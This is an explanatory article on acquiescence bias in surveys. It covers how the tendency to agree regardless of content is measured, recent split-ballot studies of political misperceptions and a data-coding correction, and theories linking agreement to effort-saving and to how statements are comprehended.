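# Acquiescence bias: why people agree with survey statements regardless of content, and what it implies for confirmations in AI tools

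## What acquiescence is and how it is measured

In survey research, acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement, or to answer "yes" or "true", regardless of its content. For example, a respondent may agree with both "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing", even though the statements contradict each other. If the questionnaire had included only one of them, her answer would have looked normal, and the researcher would have classified her as sociable or unsociable depending on which statement it was.

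The pair comes from *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of survey methods written for psychologists. Acquiescence affects true/false and yes/no questions as well as agree/disagree questions, which ask whether the respondent agrees with a statement. Questionnaire writers like these formats because they are easy to write and administer. Because acquiescence is a tendency, one contradictory pair is weak evidence of it. The respondent may have overlooked the "don't", or may enjoy dinner with friends and dread office parties. Researchers infer acquiescence only when agreement exceeds disagreement across many people or many statements.

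The idea began with school tests in the 1940s, when the psychologist Lee Cronbach found that some students reliably lean towards "true" on true/false examinations, according to Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets*. A student who knows nothing and marks "true" 70% of the time gets 70% of the true statements right but only 30% of the false ones. A well-prepared student gets nearly all of both right, so the false statements separate the two students much better. Cronbach counted acquiescence among the "response sets", habits or passing dispositions that lead a person to answer differently than he would if the same content came in another form. According to Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, early researchers first saw it as a difference in how likely people are to agree with items they are "at a loss to answer", because they lack the knowledge, are unsure what the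 item means or cannot tell which answer would look better. Krosnick's definition drops that condition, so it allows for acquiescence even in a person with a settled and clear opinion on the topic, who should show none on the early view.

### What acquiescence is not

People also shade their answers to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. For example, respondents understate their drinking and overstate their churchgoing, according to *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center. The direction of this error depends on the content of the statement. Given "I sometimes drink too much", a respondent who wants to look good disagrees and an acquiescent one agrees. Given "I give regularly to charity", both agree, so that answer alone doesn't show which bias is at work. Messick's encyclopedia article distinguishes the two,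 and he expects acquiescence on attitude and personality scales mainly where a statement is so vague or neutral that neither answer looks better.

Careless answering is harder to separate from acquiescence. *Response Styles in Survey Research*, by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, reviews response styles, the consistent ways people use answer options regardless of the question. It lists careless, random or purposeless answering as a separate category, with no predicted direction. A respondent who flips a coin for each answer will agree with both halves of a contradictory pair a quarter of the time and disagree with both just as often, so double agreement is weak evidence of acquiescence until researchers compare it with double disagreement. A respondent who always ticks the first box is harder to identify, because if that box is "agree", her answers look exactly like acquiescence. Krosnick reports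 that people favour the early options on printed lists. Reversing the order of the options for half the respondents helps to distinguish the two habits.

Acquiescence also differs from accepting a preselected option, because an acquiescent respondent chooses to agree. When an online form opens with "yes" already ticked, a person can leave it ticked without answering anything, and the same inertia would preserve a preselected "no".

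### The four steps of answering

Psychologists largely agree on what a careful respondent does, which Krosnick describes in four steps. She interprets the question, recalls relevant information, combines it into a single judgement, and chooses the answer option that fits that judgement best. To respond to "I enjoy socializing", for example, she has to decide whether a work lunch counts as socializing, recall last month's party and the invitation she turned down, weigh one against the other, and decide whether a mild liking amounts to "agree".

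Interpreting a statement takes considerable work. The respondent takes in the words, groups them into concepts, works out how the concepts relate, and then retains only the meaning, not the wording. If she has lost the "don't" by that point, she carries the wrong meaning through the remaining steps and honestly answers a different statement from the one she was given.

The same double agreement could also start later in the process. She might recall only the evenings she enjoyed when she reads one statement, and only the ones she hated when she reads the other. Or she might skip recall and judgement and tick whichever answer seems agreeable. Her answers would be identical in each case, and the rival explanations of acquiescence differ largely over which step goes wrong.

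### Reversed pairs

The most direct measure is to give the same person a statement and a reversed statement, one worded so that agreeing with it contradicts agreeing with the original. The researcher then counts the people who agree with both and the people who disagree with both. Take an invented group of 100 people:

| | Agree with the reverse | Reject the reverse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agree with the statement** | 20 | 45 | 65 |
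| **Reject the statement** | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Of these people, 45 are consistently for and 25 consistently against. The remaining 30 contradict themselves, 20 by agreeing twice and 10 by disagreeing twice. (The invented figures are not far from life: in seven studies that Krosnick averaged, 22% agreed with both statements and 10% disagreed with both.)

This method depends on the reversed statement being a true opposite, but many apparent opposites leave room for a middle position. Someone indifferent to parties can consistently reject both "I love parties" and "I hate parties", and will still be counted in the double-disagreement cell. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas add that good reversals are often hard to write, and that odd answers to them may come from how people interpret the wording. Some critics take this doubt much further. When a reversed statement is close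 to the original, respondents tend to search their memories for new and different information, so the two answers may not have the same basis.

### Split-ballot experiments

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different wordings of the same question, and each respondent sees only one. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, so a difference in their answers beyond sampling error must come from the wording.

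Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, used this design for 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. For example, some respondents read "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others read that he did not. The wording was randomized separately for each person and question, so everyone saw a mixture of original and negated statements. Hill and Roberts counted people as believers if they answered "true" to the original or "false" to the negation, and treated "don't know" as not believing. Without acquiescence, both wordings should produce the same number of apparent believers, apart from sampling error. Acquiescence makes the number higher for the original wording.

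Suppose a researcher had put the invented group through such an experiment, with enough people on each side for chance to even out. She would find that 65% agree with the statement and 55% reject its reverse, a gap of 10 points. Write F for the people consistently for, B for those who agree with both and N for those who disagree with both. Then:

- agree with the statement = F + B = 45 + 20 = 65
- reject the reverse = F + N = 45 + 10 = 55
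- gap = (F + B) − (F + N) = B − N = 20 − 10 = 10

Consistent supporters cancel out, and consistent opponents are never counted. The gap is therefore agreement with both statements minus disagreement with both, or net agreement. It is not the share of people who acquiesce, because each double disagreement offsets one double agreement. In the example, 20 people agreed with both statements and 10 disagreed with both, so the gap is 10 even though 30 people contradicted themselves.

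How much inconsistency can hide behind the same result? The figures of 65 and 55 would also come out if 10 people agreed with both and nobody disagreed with both. They would come out equally if 45 agreed with both and 35 disagreed with both, leaving 20 consistent supporters and no consistent opponents at all. So a researcher who has only the two percentages knows that somewhere between 10 and 80 of every 100 people would contradict themselves, which is not much to know. A gap of zero is no proof of consistency either, since it requires only that the two kinds of contradiction be equally common. (A "don't know" option complicates the sum a little. People who agree with the statement and are unsure about its reverse widen the gap, and people who are unsure about the statement and reject its reverse narrow it.)

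Net agreement is still the right quantity for many purposes, because it is what distorts a published percentage. Hill and Roberts correct for it by assuming that acquiescence is, on average, equally strong for the original and negated wordings. If so, it raises one estimate by as much as it lowers the other, and true support is at the midpoint, here 60%. Using the midpoint means counting the 45 consistent supporters and guessing that half of the 30 people who contradicted themselves also held the view. If only 10 of them did, true support would be 55%, but the two percentages would be the same.

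A split ballot also requires a true opposite of each statement, which can be hard to write. One of Hill and Roberts's original statements said that Barack Obama was not born in the United States and has no authentic birth certificate. The negated version said that he was born there and does have one. Someone who accepted the birthplace but doubted the certificate could reject both, so the two statements are not strict opposites. Probably few people hold that view. Hill and Roberts acknowledge that negation was not always simple, and they ran a further analysis on only the unambiguous cases. The problem would be harder to limit with vaguer statements.

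### Measures without a matched reverse

Researchers can also estimate acquiescence by comparing an agree/disagree question with a forced-choice question, which names two opposing views and asks the respondent to pick one. Half the sample reads "I enjoy socializing: agree or disagree?" and the other half reads "Do you enjoy socializing, or do you not enjoy it?" If more people agree with the statement than pick the same view from the pair, the excess is the estimate of acquiescence. Pew Research Center recommends offering alternative statements as the better practice. Some of the difference will have another cause, though, because spelling out the opposing view may lead respondents to consider arguments that had not occurred to them. The order of the two views can also affect answers. Krosnick finds that people lean towards the early options when they read a list of categories and mostly towards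 the late ones when they hear it, so careful researchers rotate the order.

Researchers can also remove the content altogether. *Response tendency in a questionnaire without questions* describes how 197 Dutch psychology freshmen filled in a form that had answer options but no questions. The students preferred "yes", "true" and "satisfied" to their opposites, as American subjects had in a 1954 study. Unlike the earlier study, the Dutch one did not find that the position of the options mattered. Only a leaning towards positive answers could produce this pattern. But the students had no opinion to override, so the result fits the early idea that acquiescence is a habit of people who do not know what to answer. Researchers can infer little from it about how the same students would respond to a statement on which they had a view.

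Statistical models go further and give each person an agreement score. The simplest version extends the logic of the reversed pair. Let answers run from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree", and suppose that each answer is the sum of the person's opinion, her general push towards agreement and some random error:

- answer to the statement = opinion + push + error
- answer to the reverse = −opinion + push + error

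Half the sum of a person's answers to a statement and its reverse estimates the push, because the opinion cancels out. Half the difference estimates the opinion. Someone who answers +1 to both has an estimated push of 1 and an opinion of 0. Someone who answers +2 to the statement and 0 to the reverse also has an estimated push of 1, but an opinion of 1. Counting only people who agree with both would miss the second person, because she didn't agree with the reverse.

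In practice, researchers fit such models to a balanced set of many statements, with an "agreement factor" in place of the push. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas note that the usual version assumes the factor affects every statement equally, which makes the model solvable. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the early research, which expected acquiescence mainly on items people cannot answer. The usual version also leaves out other response styles, such as a preference for the ends of the scale. Some newer models, which treat the answers as ordered categories, estimate that preference separately but require specialised software.

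Finally, a researcher can count how often a person agrees with many statements on unrelated topics, such as taxes, gardening, health and television. No single opinion would lead someone to agree with all of them, so a high count suggests a habit. If the statements share a theme, the count will also reflect real views about it. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend at least 10 to 14 statements for each response style in studies of response styles, and five in ordinary surveys. They also report that De Beuckelaer, Weijters and Rutten compared counts from statements already in a questionnaire for other purposes with counts from a set chosen for its variety. Both methods gave the same overall proportion of acquiescence, but their scores for individual respondents correlated poorly.

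## How large the effect is and what it distorts

Krosnick put the average size of acquiescence at about 10% in his 1999 review. He based the estimate on dozens of studies, which he averaged separately for each method:

| Comparison | Studies | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers to opposite statements | more than 40 | −.22 |
| Agree with an assertion, against reject its opposite | 10 | 52% against 42% |
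| Agree with an assertion, against pick the same view in a forced choice | 8 | 14 points more agreement |
| Agree with both a statement and its reverse, against disagree with both | 7 | 22% against 10% |

Krosnick gives no formula for deriving "about 10%" from these results, but the last three rows are easy to convert. The gap between 52% and 42% is 10 points, the gap between 22% and 10% is 12, and the forced-choice comparison gives 14. The first two both measure net agreement, so their closeness is reassuring.

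The 14 points measure the gap between agree/disagree and forced-choice questions, not the gap between two opposite wordings. Suppose that 47% of people hold a view, and that acquiescence moves 5 people in every 100 towards agreement, whichever way the statement is worded. Then 52% agree with the assertion and 42% reject its opposite, as in Krosnick's averages. A forced-choice question free of acquiescence would find 47%, so the agree/disagree question should exceed it by 5 points, not 14. Perhaps the eight forced-choice studies used statements that invite more acquiescence, or perhaps much of the 14 points comes from respondents who change their minds when they see the opposing view spelled out. In either case, "about 10%" is best read as the gap between two opposite wordings, which puts the error in a single published percentage nearer 5 points.

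The correlation of −.22 looks like the most dramatic of the four results, because perfectly consistent and error-free answers would give −1. It is also the hardest to interpret. If everyone leaned towards agreement by the same amount, all the answers would shift together and the correlation would stay at −1. What weakens it is variation between people in how far they lean, and plain random error. In the additive model of opinion, push and error, if the three are unrelated:

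correlation = (variance of push − variance of opinion) ÷ total variance

If the total variance is 1, a correlation of −.22 can result from an opinion variance of .50, an acquiescence variance of .28 and an error variance of .22, or from an opinion variance of .22, no acquiescence variance and an error variance of .78. That correlation, the average based on the most studies, is therefore compatible with a lot of acquiescence or with none. The evidence for acquiescence has to come from the percentages, because random error alone would not make them lean in either direction.

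### Answers to questions nobody asked

Some of Krosnick's evidence comes from studies without questions. The experimenters gave people the options "agree" and "disagree" and told them to guess which answers the experimenter was imagining. Random guesses would split about evenly, but people guessed "agree" much more often. Both male and female Dutch students in *Response tendency in a questionnaire without questions* also guessed "agree" more often, although the 1954 American study had found a difference between the sexes.

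Krosnick gives no average for these studies, so they add nothing to the figure of 10%. Their results may also have a mundane explanation. People who have filled in many forms may have noticed that "agree" is the more common answer, which makes it a sensible guess about what somebody else has in mind.

Factual questions are more useful here because the researcher can check the answers against the truth and doesn't need to write a perfect opposite. Krosnick reports that people answer yes/no and true/false questions correctly more often when the correct answer is "yes" or "true". When studies compare people's factual reports with an informant's, the two disagree more often if the first person said "yes". Acquiescence would produce both patterns, because some people would say "yes" regardless of the facts, which adds correct answers when "yes" is right and false ones when it is wrong. People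 who admit they are guessing on a true/false question also choose "true" more often than "false".

### Political claims from 2023 to 2026

Hill and Roberts estimated the effect more recently, using split-ballot experiments on political claims. On 52 of their 53 questions, the original wording produced more apparent believers than the negated wording did. One question tested the true claim that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails in the Hillary Clinton case on 28 October 2016. With the original wording, 64% of respondents appeared to believe it, compared with only 22% with the negated wording. Hill and Roberts's correction method takes the midpoint, 43%, as the best estimate, so the original wording overstated the belief by about half. This matches the upper limit in their abstract, which reports inflation of "up to 50%".

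Most of the differences were smaller, though some were still large enough to change a headline. In the original wording, 24% agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, while 12% disagreed with the reversed statement that people do not need to be violent. The American respondents gave much the same answers to both wordings of a claim that the Chinese government created the coronavirus as a weapon. The one exception among the 53 was a question about whether the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, for which the share of believers was 12.5 percentage points lower with the original wording.

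The gaps tended to be larger in the Chinese sample, and reached 43 points for the claim that Barack Obama was born abroad. Hill and Roberts suggest this is because many of the rumours were American and so unfamiliar to these respondents, which would fit the early view that people tend to agree when they don't know what to answer. Paying respondents for correct answers did not remove the effect. The bias averaged 8.9 points on questions with an unambiguous opposite and 7.3 on the others, so loose negations did not explain it either.

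Hill and Roberts made a mistake when they analyzed who acquiesced. They first reported more acquiescence among people with less education, as most survey researchers would have expected. But the survey company had coded 14 of the 2,055 respondents in the December 2020 American survey as −3105 on an eight-category education scale. The code meant "none of the above", and Hill and Roberts treated it as an amount of education.

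Fourteen people in a sample of two thousand accounted for more than 99% of all the variation in "education", though so few would normally make little difference. A regression weights each person by the square of their distance from the average, and these 14 were about 3,100 units away from everyone else. The estimated effect of education was therefore in practice a comparison between 14 people of unknown schooling and the rest of the sample.

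Once Hill and Roberts removed the 14 values, the result reversed, and acquiescence rose with education. They published a correction in January 2025, in which they called the new result surprising and asked for further study. Their main findings did not change, since these did not depend on the education variable. (They add, rather gracefully, that education coefficients estimated to five significant digits should have caught their attention.)

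*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) traces the new result mostly to respondents who said they had a postgraduate degree. About 35% of them appeared to believe the false claim that the Clinton Foundation bought $137 million in illegal arms when they saw the original wording, compared with 14% when they saw the negated wording. In the other education groups, roughly 20% appeared to believe it under either wording. The self-described postgraduates were also the group most likely to endorse false claims that flattered either party, so partisanship is an unlikely cause.

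Cruz and colleagues considered three explanations. First, some of the postgraduates might have falsely claimed a degree and answered the rest of the survey carelessly. Second, educated people might half remember the events of 2016 and defer to the researchers on the details. Third, they might dislike admitting ignorance. In the original survey, only 32% of the postgraduates' answers were "not sure", compared with 45% among people with a high school education or less, and a person who avoids "not sure" has more chances to acquiesce.

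To test these explanations, they ran the experiment again in August 2025 on two online panels, Lucid and Bovitz–Forthright. Hill and Roberts had used Lucid for the American survey. Bovitz–Forthright has a better record for answer quality, and it let them check each person's stated education against the company's profile of that person. They added eight claims about the 2024 election, which people should remember better, and a short test of political knowledge. They also gave a random part of each sample a "not sure" option.

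| | Original survey (Lucid, 2020) | Replication (Lucid, 2025) | Replication (Bovitz, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,400 | 2,193 | 3,036 |
| Gap between the wordings, in points | 14.7 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Change in the gap per step of education, in points | +2.2 | +1.2 | −0.3 |

(The original survey has fewer respondents here because the analysis leaves out people with no party allegiance. "Not sure" counts as half a belief in all three columns.)

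The strange result appeared again on Lucid, the original platform, but it was smaller. The original increase of 2.2 points per step adds up to about 15 points between the bottom and the top of the eight-step education scale, and the new Lucid sample showed a little over half of that. On the Bovitz panel, the average gap was about a third of the original, and the researchers could not distinguish the effect of education from chance.

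The results for the newer claims were evidence against deference as an explanation. One statement said that the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed credible reports of pets being eaten, and its opposite said that he had denied receiving any. On the Bovitz panel, the wording made no significant difference at any level of education, and belief in the rumour fell from roughly 35% among the least educated to 25% among postgraduates. On Lucid, the wording made a difference of nearly 25 points, but only among self-described postgraduates. They did not need to rely on a faded memory, because the story had been widely reported the year before. Political knowledge did not correlate with acquiescence either. On the Bovitz panel, the gaps were largest when respondents could choose "not sure", but that option did not account for the education pattern.

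That leaves the careless and fraudulent respondents, and a few of them would be enough to produce the gap. In an invented sample of 1,000 people, 900 answer in good faith and show a gap of 5 points, and 100 answer "true" to everything. A person who always answers "true" counts as a believer under the original wording and a disbeliever under the negated one, so this group has a gap of 100 points. The gap for the whole sample is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 points, very close to the gap in the original survey.

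Now suppose that 90 of the honest respondents have a postgraduate degree and that 45 of the careless ones claim to have one. A third of the apparent postgraduates are then careless, and the gap in this group is about 37 points, compared with 11 among everyone else. Honest postgraduates are rare, so a small number of false ones can make up a large share of the group. People who answer at random would not produce this gap, because they endorse both wordings equally often, so the bad respondents on Lucid must have leaned towards "true".

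The 14.7 points were acquiescence in the sense that these respondents did agree regardless of content, but they are a poor guide to how the general public answers. The 4.9 points from the Bovitz panel are probably a better guide, although people chose which panel to join and the two groups may differ in ways other than honesty and care. By the reasoning about midpoints, a gap of 4.9 points means an error of about 2.5 points in a single percentage. That is well below what Krosnick's averages imply, but his studies covered many other topics and survey methods, so the comparison is loose.

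### Why attention checks did not solve the problem

Researchers usually screen out careless respondents with attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them can answer. Hill and Roberts used at least one in every survey and excluded people who failed, so the strange education result came from respondents who had already passed this screening.

Cruz and colleagues used a more demanding check. Respondents read a short passage about stadium licences and answered three multiple-choice questions on it. The researchers kept everyone in the data to compare those who passed with those who failed. Only 41% of respondents on Lucid answered all three questions correctly, compared with 66% on Bovitz.

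The check did pick out many of the worst respondents. At an average level of education, the Lucid estimates imply a gap of roughly 18 points among people who got every question wrong and 9 among people who got every one right. But 9 points is still nearly twice the gap among the Bovitz respondents who passed, and even in this best group on Lucid acquiescence rose slightly with education, by 0.8 points per step. (That last figure is only marginally significant.)

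People who pass a reading test may still answer "true" without thinking, because the test measures attention to one passage at one moment. A respondent may read that passage carefully and then rush through a list of twenty political claims. People who take surveys for money also have good reason to learn to recognize these tests. Passing also doesn't show that respondents have told the truth about themselves. Someone who invents a degree to qualify for a survey may be attentive where it affects her payment. The data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but each would leave careless answers in a sample that had passed.

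### False relationships between unrelated things

Acquiescence does more damage when some people acquiesce more than others. If everyone acquiesced equally, an error of 3 or 5 points would be tolerable for many purposes, because comparisons between groups would still be accurate. Cruz and colleagues cite Angus Campbell and his co-authors, who warned in 1960 that research on authoritarian personalities was at risk because less educated people agreed more. On a scale where agreement always counted as authoritarian, these people would score as more authoritarian whatever they thought. Hill and Roberts found a similar problem more recently with partisanship. Americans are more likely to believe fake news that suits their own side, but for the most widely reported fake stories this relationship was 45% weaker when the researchers used the negated wordings.

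Two scales can even appear related when the only thing they have in common is the answer format. Imagine a scale of ten statements about the pleasures of gardening and another of ten statements about how trustworthy banks are. A person's score is the number of statements she agrees with. People who are cool towards gardening agree with 3 and keen people agree with 7, and the same goes for banks, with no connection between the two opinions. Half the people in every group also agree with 2 further statements on each scale, whatever the statements say. That makes eight groups, which are all the same size:

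| Gardening | Banks | Scores without extra agreement | Scores with extra agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Cool | 3 and 3 | 5 and 5 |
| Cool | Keen | 3 and 7 | 5 and 9 |
| Keen | Cool | 7 and 3 | 9 and 5 |
| Keen | Keen | 7 and 7 | 9 and 9 |

The two scales are unrelated within either column of scores, but they correlate at .20 when the columns are combined, because the people with extra agreement score higher on both. Opinions contribute a variance of 4 to each scale and extra agreement contributes 1. Only the extra agreement is shared, so the correlation is 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = .20. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, an article on high-stakes tests, treats such inflation as typical of response styles.

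The same mechanism can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose that keen gardeners trust banks slightly less, with a true correlation of −.10. The opinions then contribute a covariance of −0.4, the extra agreement still adds 1, and the observed correlation is 0.6 ÷ 5 = +.12. A researcher would report that gardeners trust banks more. If every statement about banks had described them as untrustworthy, the extra agreement would instead have made the negative correlation look stronger than it is.

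The example somewhat overstates the distortion, because it assumes that people who acquiesce on one scale do so just as much on the other. Krosnick reports that acquiescence on different sets of agree/disagree questions correlates at only .34 on average, even within one sitting. With that figure, the false correlation of .20 shrinks to about .07, and the true correlation of −.10 would be measured as about −.01, so the relationship nearly disappears but doesn't change sign. Wrong signs should therefore be most common where the true relationship is weak or acquiescence is unusually strong.

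Acquiescence distorts results in real data. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026), published in *Political Behavior*, covers agree/disagree scales for dispositions such as populism, conspiracism, racism and sexism. Criterion validity is the extent to which a scale relates as it should to other variables, and political scientists mostly use these scales to study such relationships. Across 160 tests, acquiescence could severely distort the size of a relationship and sometimes gave it the wrong sign. The amount of acquiescence varied between samples and between dispositions, so subtracting a fixed amount will not correct the results. In *Agree to agree*, Swatton (2024) compared two similar British datasets and found that scales with all items worded in the same direction distorted the distribution of political beliefs and could alter regression results.

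The obvious remedy is a balanced scale, with as many reversed statements as original ones, so that extra agreement raises the score on one half and lowers it on the other. In the gardening example, this removes the false correlation. *True or False* (2019) used balanced scales of social and emotional skills with 12,987 students aged 11 to 18 in the Brazilian state of São Paulo, and found that the reversed statements predicted outside criteria better than the original ones did.

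Reversed statements might seem to predict the criterion better because they make students think harder, but acquiescence could produce the same result by itself. If students who agree with everything also tend to do worse on the criterion, their extra agreement makes their scores too high on the original statements, which weakens the prediction, and too low on the reversed ones, which strengthens it. Part of the reversed statements' apparent advantage would then come from the bias. Balancing the scale offsets the two errors only if acquiescence is about equally strong on both halves, and statistical correction is no more reliable. In tests reported in *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, the estimated relationships changed with both the balance of the scale and the choice of model.

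## Agreement as a way to save effort

Answering a survey question carefully takes effort, and a long questionnaire requires dozens of careful answers. Krosnick used this fact to explain acquiescence in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). He proposed that some respondents settle for a good enough answer when the best one would take a lot of mental effort. He called this satisficing, a term he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon.

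Some people work hard at a survey because they enjoy the mental challenge or hope that their employer or government will act on the results. Others take part to meet a course requirement, or because they said yes to the interviewer without much thought. Even a willing respondent may feel after a few questions that she has done her share. She can then go through all four steps of answering less thoroughly, which Krosnick calls weak satisficing, or skip recall and judgement altogether, which he calls strong satisficing. Both can lead her to answer "agree", and many cases fall somewhere in between.

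### Stopping after the reasons to agree

Imagine a respondent with no settled view who reads "The city should build more cycle lanes". To answer well, she would search her memory for reasons on both sides. Krosnick argues that most people begin with reasons to agree because of confirmatory bias, the tendency to test an idea by looking for evidence in its favour. She remembers that a van once knocked a friend off his bicycle. If she kept going, she would also remember the parking spaces lost to the last cycle lane and the months of roadworks. But she is tired, or finds this kind of thinking hard, so she stops after the first memory and agrees, because she has recalled only evidence in favour.

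If the questionnaire had said "The city should not build more cycle lanes", she would have thought of the parking spaces first and agreed with that statement instead. Both answers would be sincere, because each matches the judgement she had reached when she stopped thinking.

Acquiescence of the usual size can arise even if few people stop early. Suppose that 100 people can all think of reasons on both sides, and that a full search would leave half of them in favour of a statement and half against. Ten of them, five from each half, always stop after the reasons to agree. Then 45 + 10 = 55 people agree with the statement, but only 45 reject its reverse. This 10-point gap matches the one in Krosnick's averages, so one hasty respondent in ten would be enough to produce it. Hasty respondents never disagree with both statements, so people who do must have another reason, such as a middle position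 or a mistake.

This kind of acquiescence also depends on finding at least one reason to agree. Someone who reads "The city should ban bicycles" may find none, and so have no reason to stop considering the statement. Weak satisficing should therefore produce a lot of agreement with statements that have plausible arguments on both sides, and very little with absurd ones.

### Agreeing without looking

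A strong satisficer reads the statement superficially and never consults her own opinion. According to Krosnick, she looks in the wording for a cue to an answer she can choose easily and defend if she has to. A statement with "agree" and "disagree" beneath it provides one, because agreeing with people is more polite than contradicting them. She wants to finish the question, and politeness only determines which easy answer she picks.

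Agreeing is only one way for a respondent to save effort. Krosnick's list of shortcuts also includes choosing the neutral midpoint of a scale, answering "don't know", supporting the status quo and choosing at random. So the wish to save effort does not by itself explain why people agree. The explanation also needs a reason they choose agreement over the other shortcuts, which is confirmatory bias in weak satisficing and politeness in strong satisficing. Evidence that respondents are hurrying supports only the effort-saving part of this explanation.

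If acquiescent respondents are saving effort, they should take other shortcuts in the questionnaire too, and Krosnick reports that they do. People who acquiesce are also likely to give a whole series of objects the same rating and to choose "no opinion" when a question offers it.

Strong satisficing is close to carelessness. In *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) distinguish careless respondents, who overlook an item's content, from acquiescent ones, who pay attention to it but go wrong at a later step. Krosnick's strong satisficer, who reads superficially, doesn't fit neatly into either category. Neither do the suspect respondents on the Lucid panel who leaned towards "true". Researchers could remove them from the data as bad respondents or regard them as the most extreme cases of satisficing.

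### Accepting a statement in order to understand it

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed a theory that would explain why the bias is towards agreement without relying on politeness or a search for reasons. In this theory, inspired by the philosopher Spinoza, understanding a statement already involves accepting it as true. Rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes more effort. Vésteinsdóttir, Asgeirsdottir and colleagues explain in *Item-pair measures of acquiescence* that a person who is distracted, tired or unsure what the statement means may never take that step.

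Two other psychologists, Knowles and Condon, applied this theory to questionnaires in 1999. A respondent who reads "I am a patient person" automatically accepts it while she works out what it means. She can then reconsider, perhaps by remembering how she behaved in a queue, and keep or reject the statement. If she lacks the ability or motivation to reconsider, her initial acceptance becomes her answer. The same thing happens when she reads "I am an impatient person", so she agrees with both.

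*Uncovering the role of foreign language on acquiescence* describes how Knowles and Condon tested this. Participants chose "It's me" or "It's not me" to say whether statements described them. They chose "It's me" more often under a higher cognitive load, meaning heavier demands on their mental capacity. They also took much longer to choose "It's not me". The cognitive load result is more informative because it links agreement to a lack of spare capacity, not merely to a type of person.

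Answering times are harder to interpret. Ferrando and Anguiano-Carrasco (2012) explain that acquiescent people should answer quickly because they rush through the reconsideration, and they cite Knowles and Condon's finding that yea-sayers and nay-sayers both took less time. The theory predicts that yea-sayers will be fast, but if rejection always takes an additional step, habitual nay-sayers should be slow. Perhaps saying "no" to everything is also a shortcut. If so, quick answers indicate shortcuts in general and don't particularly support the idea that acceptance comes first.

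There is also another explanation for why "no" takes longer. In a model by the psychologists Carpenter and Just, which Nieto and colleagues summarize, a respondent compares the statement with what she believes about herself. The comparison takes more mental operations if the two don't match, and more again if the statement contains a negation. For someone who believes she is introverted, the model ranks four statements from easiest to hardest:

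| Statement | Consistent answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| I am introverted | Agree | 1 (easiest) |
| I am extroverted | Disagree | 2 |
| I am not introverted | Disagree | 3 |
| I am not extroverted | Agree | 4 (hardest) |

Agreeing is easier than disagreeing with the two affirmative statements, as Gilbert's theory predicts, but disagreeing is easier with the two negated ones. If people accepted every statement as they read it, an introvert should find "I am not extroverted" easy, since she only has to leave her initial acceptance alone. Nieto and colleagues report that a series of experiments by Swain and others confirmed the order in the table, both for how hard people found the statements and for how often they answered inconsistently.

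A defender of Gilbert's theory could reply that a negated statement takes two operations. The reader first understands, and so accepts, "I am extroverted", and only then applies the "not". This would explain why the fourth statement is so hard. But the initial acceptance would then work against agreement whenever a statement contained a negation, and a tired reader would be left believing the opposite of what it said. The theory could no longer explain why people agree with "I don't enjoy socializing" as well as "I enjoy socializing", which is the sort of contradiction it was supposed to explain. (It would still work for reversed statements without a negation, such as "I am an impatient person".)

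### Hard questions, guessing and fatigue

Krosnick expects more satisficing when the task is difficult or when the respondent's ability or motivation is low. Obscure wording, distractions, facts that are hard to recall and an interviewer who reads too fast all make a task more difficult. Ability includes skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic and having an opinion ready. Motivation depends on whether the respondent enjoys thinking, cares about the topic and believes the survey will be useful. It also depends on the interviewer's behaviour and on fatigue.

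Krosnick's review cites studies that found more acquiescence when questions were hard, when respondents were tired, when researchers had encouraged them to guess, and when interviews were conducted by telephone. Acquiescence was also more common among people with more limited cognitive skills and people who do not like to think. Krosnick concludes that the other explanations cannot account for this evidence. The evidence is impressive taken together, but some of the findings fit other explanations equally well.

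A student who guesses on a true/false exam usually wants the marks, so if encouraging her to guess makes her agree more often, the reason need not be lower motivation. The encouragement may instead lead students to answer questions they would have left blank, revealing which way they lean when they have no idea. That fits the early view of acquiescence, as a habit of people who don't know what to answer, at least as well as it fits the view that people agree to save effort.

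Researchers can test the role of difficulty more directly by rewriting the statements. Faculti's *Item wording and response scales in personality inventories* summarizes an experiment that compared original personality statements with simplified versions, and a five-point answer scale with a four-point scale that had no midpoint. The simpler wording reduced the variance in answers due to acquiescence, especially among less educated respondents. Changing the scale had no effect. This suggests that at least some acquiescence begins when people interpret the statement, before they choose an answer.

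Variance here measures how much people differ in their tendency to agree. The experiment therefore shows that simpler statements made respondents more alike in this tendency, but not that they reduced it on average. Still, if hard wording leads some people to agree and leaves others unaffected, simplifying it should make respondents more alike.

Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues found no sign that people agree more with difficult statements. They asked students at the University of Iceland to complete the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire of 44 statements, and studied 16 pairs of statements with opposite implications. They also interviewed 12 other people about the wording of these 32 statements and classified 14 as difficult, for reasons such as an interviewee not understanding a word or the statement combining two descriptions with different implications. On average, 55.1% of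 the students agreed with the difficult statements and 54.0% with the other 18.

These averages cannot rule out a sizeable effect, because the statements differed so much in content. Agreement with the difficult ones ranged from 16% to 88%. With only 14 statements in one group and 18 in the other, the difference of 1.1 points has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points, which is larger than Krosnick's estimate of the entire acquiescence effect. Agreement with both halves of a pair is a better measure than agreement with single statements. It averaged about 22% in the 12 pairs with at least one difficult statement and 18% in the other four. Krosnick would predict a difference in this direction, but four pairs are too few to rely on.

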